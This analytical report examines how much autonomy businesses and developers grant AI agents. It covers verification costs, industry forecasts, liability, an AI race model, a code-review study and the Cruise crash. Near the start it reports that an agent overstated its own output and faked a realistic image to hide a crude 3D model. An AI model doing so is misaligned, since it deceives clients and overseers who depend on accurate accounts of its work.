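The best agent succeeds on 41.3% of projects, so it still falls short on almost six in ten. Its usefulness depends on whether somebody checks the work. If a client gives every project to the agent first, spends 11 minutes checking each attempt, and pays a professional to redo the failures, the average project needs about 17 hours of human work instead of the 29 it would take without the agent. Evaluators in the original study took about 11 minutes per attempt, but they had the professional's version to compare with. A real client would need longer, though even a five-hour check would save about a quarter of the human work. A client who accepts everything unchecked saves all 29 hours but gets substandard work most of the time.

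An agent's own account is not a reliable way to tell which projects have failed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes agents as overly optimistic about their own output. When asked for a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 produced a crude model and used an image generator to fake a good picture of the room, so a client who looked only at the picture would not have known the model was crude.

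A separate AI judge did not solve the problem either. When the Center for AI Safety tried one, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge had accepted every good project, about 65% of the work it passed would have been bad. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing agents but not for deciding what to send to a customer.

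Many of the failures in 2025 were easy to see, such as corrupted files or an 8-second video in place of an 8-minute one. The faked picture was harder to catch. If failures become less visible as agents improve, reviewers will need more time per project, just as companies are tempted to give them less because the success rate is rising. The index also does not measure the harm that failures cause. An ugly logo wastes some money, while a wrong measurement on a floor plan could cost much more if a builder uses it.

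### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of "agentic AI" projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. It also criticised "agent washing", in which sellers relabel chatbots and older automation as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did.

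The forecast has more than a year left to run and has not yet been confirmed or refuted. Even after it ends, it may be hard to tell whether it was right, because Gartner's announcement does not define what counts as a project or a cancellation. The announcement includes a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, 19% of whom reported significant investment in agents, but this does not show how many projects companies later abandon.

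Gartner wrote that most proposals lacked value because models were not mature enough to pursue complex goals or follow subtle instructions over time. That argument is much weaker now because models have improved greatly. The other supporting arguments have weakened less, since a more capable model doesn't give a company a clear purpose or restrict an agent's permissions.

A high cancellation rate would not show that agents had failed as a technology. Gartner thought many projects sold as agentic did not need an agent, and cancelling those is a good decision. It also expected agents to make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024. The 40% figure is also hard to interpret without the cancellation rate for other new business software.

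### Alarming figures from sellers of safeguards

Companies that sell protection against agents have a reason to make agents sound dangerous, just as companies that make agents have a reason to make them sound capable. When the consultancy BCG announced a framework for managing the risks of agents, it also said that reported AI incidents had risen 21% from 2024 to 2025, without adjusting for growth in use. Still, BCG's first piece of advice, to ask whether the job needs an agent at all, is sensible and not obviously in its own interest.

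Surveys that count companies with at least one incident can also make AI agents look less reliable than they are. The headline of Cawley (2026), *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, gives such a count. If each agent has a 1% chance of an incident in a year, a company with 100 independent agents has a 63% chance of at least one. More than half of such companies could truthfully report an incident even though 99% of their agents had caused none. The headline figure also combines trivial and serious incidents, so it doesn't measure how much harm the agents did. TechRadar, which published the article, tagged it with the name of Dataiku, a company that sells software for building and governing AI.

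### From a wrong belief to a wrong deployment

A wrong belief causes harm when it changes what a deployer does. Suppose the shop is deciding whether employees should check all 40,000 decisions its agent makes each month. Each check takes 30 seconds, and employee time costs $25 an hour. Employees catch 80% of harmful mistakes, and each one that isn't caught costs $50.

| Actual rate of harmful mistakes | Monthly cost with checks | Monthly cost without checks |
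|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $9,133 | $4,000 |
| 1% | $12,333 | $20,000 |

If the shop believes the agent's error rate is 0.2% when it is really 1%, it drops the checks and loses about $7,700 a month. If it makes the opposite mistake, it keeps checks it doesn't need and wastes about $5,100. If it refuses the agent altogether and employees need five minutes to settle a claim by hand, their wages come to about $83,000 a month, far more than the agent costs at either error rate unless its fees are very high. But the table leaves out rare disasters, which could make trusting the agent too much the worst mistake.

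A mistaken belief about when agents will become reliable can do just as much harm. If the shop dismisses its refund staff because it expects next year's agent to be reliable enough to work alone, and the agent isn't, nobody who knows how to handle refunds will be left to check the agent's work.

Hype also discourages the testing that would correct it. A sales demonstration with 20 claims would go perfectly 96% of the time if the agent made harmful mistakes in 0.2% of claims, and 82% of the time if it made them in 1%. The shop can therefore learn almost nothing from a flawless demonstration about which agent it is buying. A test on 1,000 old claims would produce about two harmful mistakes from the first agent and ten from the second. The shop can keep those claims and run the same test on later models, including those from a supplier it has turned down.

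## How commercial pressure affects the autonomy that is granted

A company can test its agent carefully, believe only what the tests support, and still grant it too much autonomy when the company keeps the benefit and other people bear part of the harm. Competition can make this problem worse, because a company that waits for approvals may lose work to one that doesn't.

### When others bear part of the harm

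Suppose a deployment's autonomy, A, ranges from 0 to 1, its benefit is 100A, and its expected harm is 100A². Each equal step in autonomy then adds the same benefit but more expected harm than the step before. The net value to society is 100A − 100A², which is highest at A = 0.5, where the benefit is 50, the expected harm is 25, and the net value is 25.

Now suppose the firm receives the whole benefit but bears only 60% of the harm. It maximises 100A − 60A² and chooses A = 0.83. The benefit rises to 83 and the harm to 69, so the net value to society falls from 25 to about 14. The firm's net gain rises from 35 to about 42, and everyone else's losses rise from 10 to about 28.

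In general, a firm that bears a share *s* of the harm chooses A = 1/(2*s*), up to a maximum of 1.

| Share of harm the firm bears | Autonomy it chooses | Benefit | Total harm | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 63 | 39 | 23 |
| 60% | 0.83 | 83 | 69 | 14 |
| 50% or less | 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A share near 50% is plausible. In the earlier estimate of the refund agent's failures, the shop bore about $5,000 of the $9,400 in expected monthly harm, and its customers bore the rest.

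The example assumes that the firm captures all the benefit. If it captured only 60% of the benefit and bore 60% of the harm, it would choose an autonomy level of 0.5, which is best for society. A firm that captures a smaller share of the benefit than it bears of the harm grants too little autonomy. The example also assumes that harm rises with autonomy, but Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. Some of the people who escape injury are pedestrians and cyclists who pay Waymo nothing, so Waymo's profit may give it too little reason to expand.

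### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a firm pay for harm to others. Suppose the firm that bears 60% of the harm must also compensate outsiders for half of their losses. It would then bear 80% of the harm and lower the autonomy it grants the system to 0.63, which would restore 86% of the value society had lost.

A negligence rule, under which the firm pays outsiders only if it was careless, could work too. If a court treats any autonomy level above 0.5 as careless, the firm earns 35 at 0.5 and less than 25 above it, so it stays at 0.5. But the court has to know that 0.5 is the right level, and nobody has the incident rates to work that out for most software agents.

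In practice, many victims never claim compensation. A gym member who loses a place on a waiting list to someone else's agent is unlikely to sue, and may not know that an agent was responsible. Even when victims do claim, a firm can't pay more than it owns, which matters when the harm is very large. Suppose a deployment has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and the firm has $50 million in assets. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the firm's expected loss is at most $50,000, or 5% of the expected harm.

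The effect of insurance depends on how the insurer sets the premium. If the firm is liable for all the harm but pays a fixed premium for full cover, more autonomy doesn't raise its costs, and it chooses A = 1. If the premium equals the expected claims at each level of autonomy, the firm chooses A = 0.5, as it would without insurance. Compulsory insurance at such a premium would also help with the billion-dollar harm, because the firm would pay about $1 million a year instead of relying on bankruptcy to limit its losses. But to set that premium, the insurer would need incident rates, which are not yet available for software agents.

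### A model of an AI race

Competition adds another reason to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. The model concerns precautions in general, and an approval step that slows a team down is one of them.

Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

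Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

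***s* = µ / (*en*)**, up to a maximum of 1

Adding rivals reduces safety because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. Safety also falls when enmity between teams is higher, or when capability matters less to winning relative to cutting precautions (a lower µ).

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with µ = 1.

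| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions most. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions when the runner-up is close behind. Adding rivals sometimes lowers the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

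In all three cases, the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had chosen complete safety. The teams take on extra danger without changing who wins, which is the best argument for an agreement among them.

### How well the race model fits developers and deployers

Some of these assumptions fit frontier developers. A few companies have models of similar ability, and outside testers publish rankings, which is close to the case in which all developers know each other's capability. Anthropic's unwillingness to be the only company following its recommendations for the industry also fits.

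Other assumptions in the model fit the AI industry badly. The model has a single winner, whereas several developers sell frontier AI systems at the same time and the lead changes hands. Developers also choose their precautions repeatedly and can learn from small failures, while the teams in the model choose once. A safer system may even sell better, but in the model safety is only a handicap. The model is more realistic if the first self-improving AI will give its owner a permanent lead than if commercial rivalry will last a long time. In either case, the percentages in the table illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate the risk of a real disaster.

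The model fits deployers less well. A shop that is second to automate its refunds still has a business, and a rival's faulty agent mostly harms the rival's own customers. If rivals drop their approval steps and cut prices, a shop that keeps its approval steps loses some sales. That gives it some reason to take risks, but much less than it would have in a race where the loser gets nothing.

### A company that ordered twice the output

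*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

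The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
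| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests with no human review grew more than these shares did, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. This may be because the human reviews that were dropped had rarely caught serious mistakes, or because the automated reviewers caught them instead. Either explanation would support giving the AI more autonomy over routine changes.

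But reversals are a weak test of quality. A change is reversed only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. The figures therefore don't include security holes that nobody has found or code that will be hard to maintain. Even if the share of changes reversed stays steady, more changes mean more faults, and reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

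The study is also weak evidence about the effect of the target itself. Output barely changed when the company announced the target. Output rose as individual developers started using AI and kept using it, which accounts for a gain of roughly 1.5-fold. The study had no similar company without a target for comparison. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so other companies may see smaller gains.

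The evidence that reviewers were overloaded is stronger. Before the surge, 10% of the merged changes that received a written human comment took more than about 63 hours, and by 2026 that figure had risen only to about 73 hours. The company kept pace by letting more changes bypass the review queue, some of them through automatic approval. A shortage of reviewers can lead a company to grant more autonomy, but it is not evidence that the changes are safe to merge unread.

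Public projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, but the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of it. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

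### Cruise and the crash of October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver had struck the woman and thrown her into the car's path. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause, and filed both reports with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found that the car had misclassified a frontal collision as a side collision, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Because of a map error, it also failed to detect that it was already in the outermost lane. In Exponent's view, a human driver would probably have hit the woman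 too, but an attentive one would not have driven on without checking what had happened. Nobody was on board the Cruise car to check, unlike Uber's car in Tempe, which had an inattentive operator.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. In meetings with officials, they played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, but they did not mention it aloud. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging. The video they showed journalists stopped before the Cruise car hit the woman. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but said the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead the regulators.

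According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise admitted in November 2024 that it had given the federal road safety agency a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise's written report left out the dragging, although the agency required details of what happened after the crash. Cruise had sent the agency the full video the same day, but did not correct the omission in another report ten days after the crash. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

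The admission deserves more weight than Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent, because the law firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview any of the regulators. However, Cruise made the admission in a settlement that let it avoid a trial, so no court tested the evidence.

The records show that concern about blame affected what Cruise told the public and officials, but not that commercial pressure led Cruise to remove human drivers too early or to miss the software fault. Cruise was in a hurry. General Motors' annual report gave its goal as delivering self-driving services "as soon as possible", though it also said that safety would determine the pace. A slower company may have found the fault, but Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both left Cruise's wider safety processes out of their investigations. Better evidence would include a record of managers overruling engineers who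 had asked for more testing.

The fines were small for a company like Cruise. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise also faced a possible $1.5 million fine over the alleged cover-up and had offered $75,000. Cruise was hurt much more when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permit three weeks after the crash, which stopped it from running driverless cars in the state. The department did so partly because it believed Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise later replaced its senior managers and laid off many of its staff.

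### What companies tell investors about AI harms

Companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. These disclosures give some indication of which harms companies expect to pay for. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings that the companies involved made before and after each one. They sorted incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk, then checked whether the company had named the incident's type.

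The companies had named the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as errors, unreliable behaviour and successful attacks on the system. They had named the risk types of 2% of social harms, which include damage to public information, democracy and the distribution of power. In half of all the incidents, the company named the type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned of harmful content in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet did not mention this risk in its filings before or afterwards.

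We would expect this if companies pay attention mainly to harm that has consequences for them. A crash can lead to a lawsuit, while damage to public debate rarely gives any one person grounds to sue. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because when Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, 29% of social harms had a matching warning before the incident, compared with 1% in the real data.

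But the law requires companies to describe risks to investors, which partly explains why the filings omit other people's losses. Allmendinger and colleagues also had no data on what the incidents cost the companies, so a harm missing from the filings may have cost the company nothing or may have had a cost it did not disclose. The 67% is also generous, because a single general sentence about inaccurate AI can match many different incidents. The study leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

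Companies that only deployed an AI system had warned of that type of risk beforehand in 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that only provided one. Deployers may assume that a general warning about defective products is enough, or that the provider will take the blame.

Allmendinger and colleagues also labelled each incident with one of the OECD's four degrees of autonomy, but their main results compare types of harm, so those results don't show whether companies are more open about autonomous systems. Tesla had given advance warning of 93% of its incidents, mostly because its filings describe crashes involving driver assistance. That figure probably reflects how visible and expensive car crashes are as much as how autonomous the cars were.

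Disclosure can reduce harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. But those filings contain actual safety records, while most AI filings only list things that might go wrong. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the AI incidents.

### Pressure to grant less autonomy

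Customers can also push for less autonomy. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes companies that restrict what their agents can do and access, and decide when a person must step in. It cites a survey of 500 large organisations by the IT company Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

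The survey records what companies say, and Infosys sells services to companies adopting new technology. Still, the answers are evidence against a general rush to full autonomy, and they suggest that a developer can win business by making an agent easier to restrict.

However, customers mainly protect themselves. A shop will insist on limits that keep an agent from emptying its bank account, but it has less reason to pay for limits that protect a stranger whose details the agent might leak. In the numerical example, customers' caution affects the 60% of the harm that the firm already bears, not the 40% that falls on others.

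Concern for reputation gives companies a reason to prevent some of that remaining harm, but only if people would find out about it and know whom to blame. People can identify the company when a robotaxi with its name on the side drags a pedestrian, but a customer who gives up on a valid refund may never learn that an agent made the decision. A company worried about its reputation may also hide information, as the Cruise case shows, which makes the next failure harder to prevent.

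Regulators can act on harm that the market ignores. They can't suspend an ordinary refund agent's permit, because it doesn't have one, but they can impose large fines. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. A company with $10 billion in turnover could owe $700 million, which would affect its plans far more than Cruise's $500,000 fine would. However, fines for prohibited practices don't apply to an agent that is legal but has too much autonomy.

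### Agreed limits and the antitrust objection

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the metric.

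Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a kind of training it doesn't capture well.

Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the idea of an agreement, since every team could be safer without changing who wins. But companies can check that rivals are keeping to a limit only if they all reveal how capable their AI systems are, and in the model an unrestrained race is riskier when teams have that information than when they don't. An agreement that required disclosure and then collapsed could therefore leave everyone worse off than before.

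The legal objection is that competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. The objection has substance, because companies could use a safety agreement to keep prices high or shut out newer rivals. The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

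A government could avoid much of this difficulty by setting the limits itself, because companies would then not need to agree with one another. It would still need a better measure of capability than perplexity. A limit on capability also leaves deployers free to decide how much autonomy to give permitted models. For example, a shop could let a model well below the limit issue every refund without review, and leave its customers to bear much of the harm.
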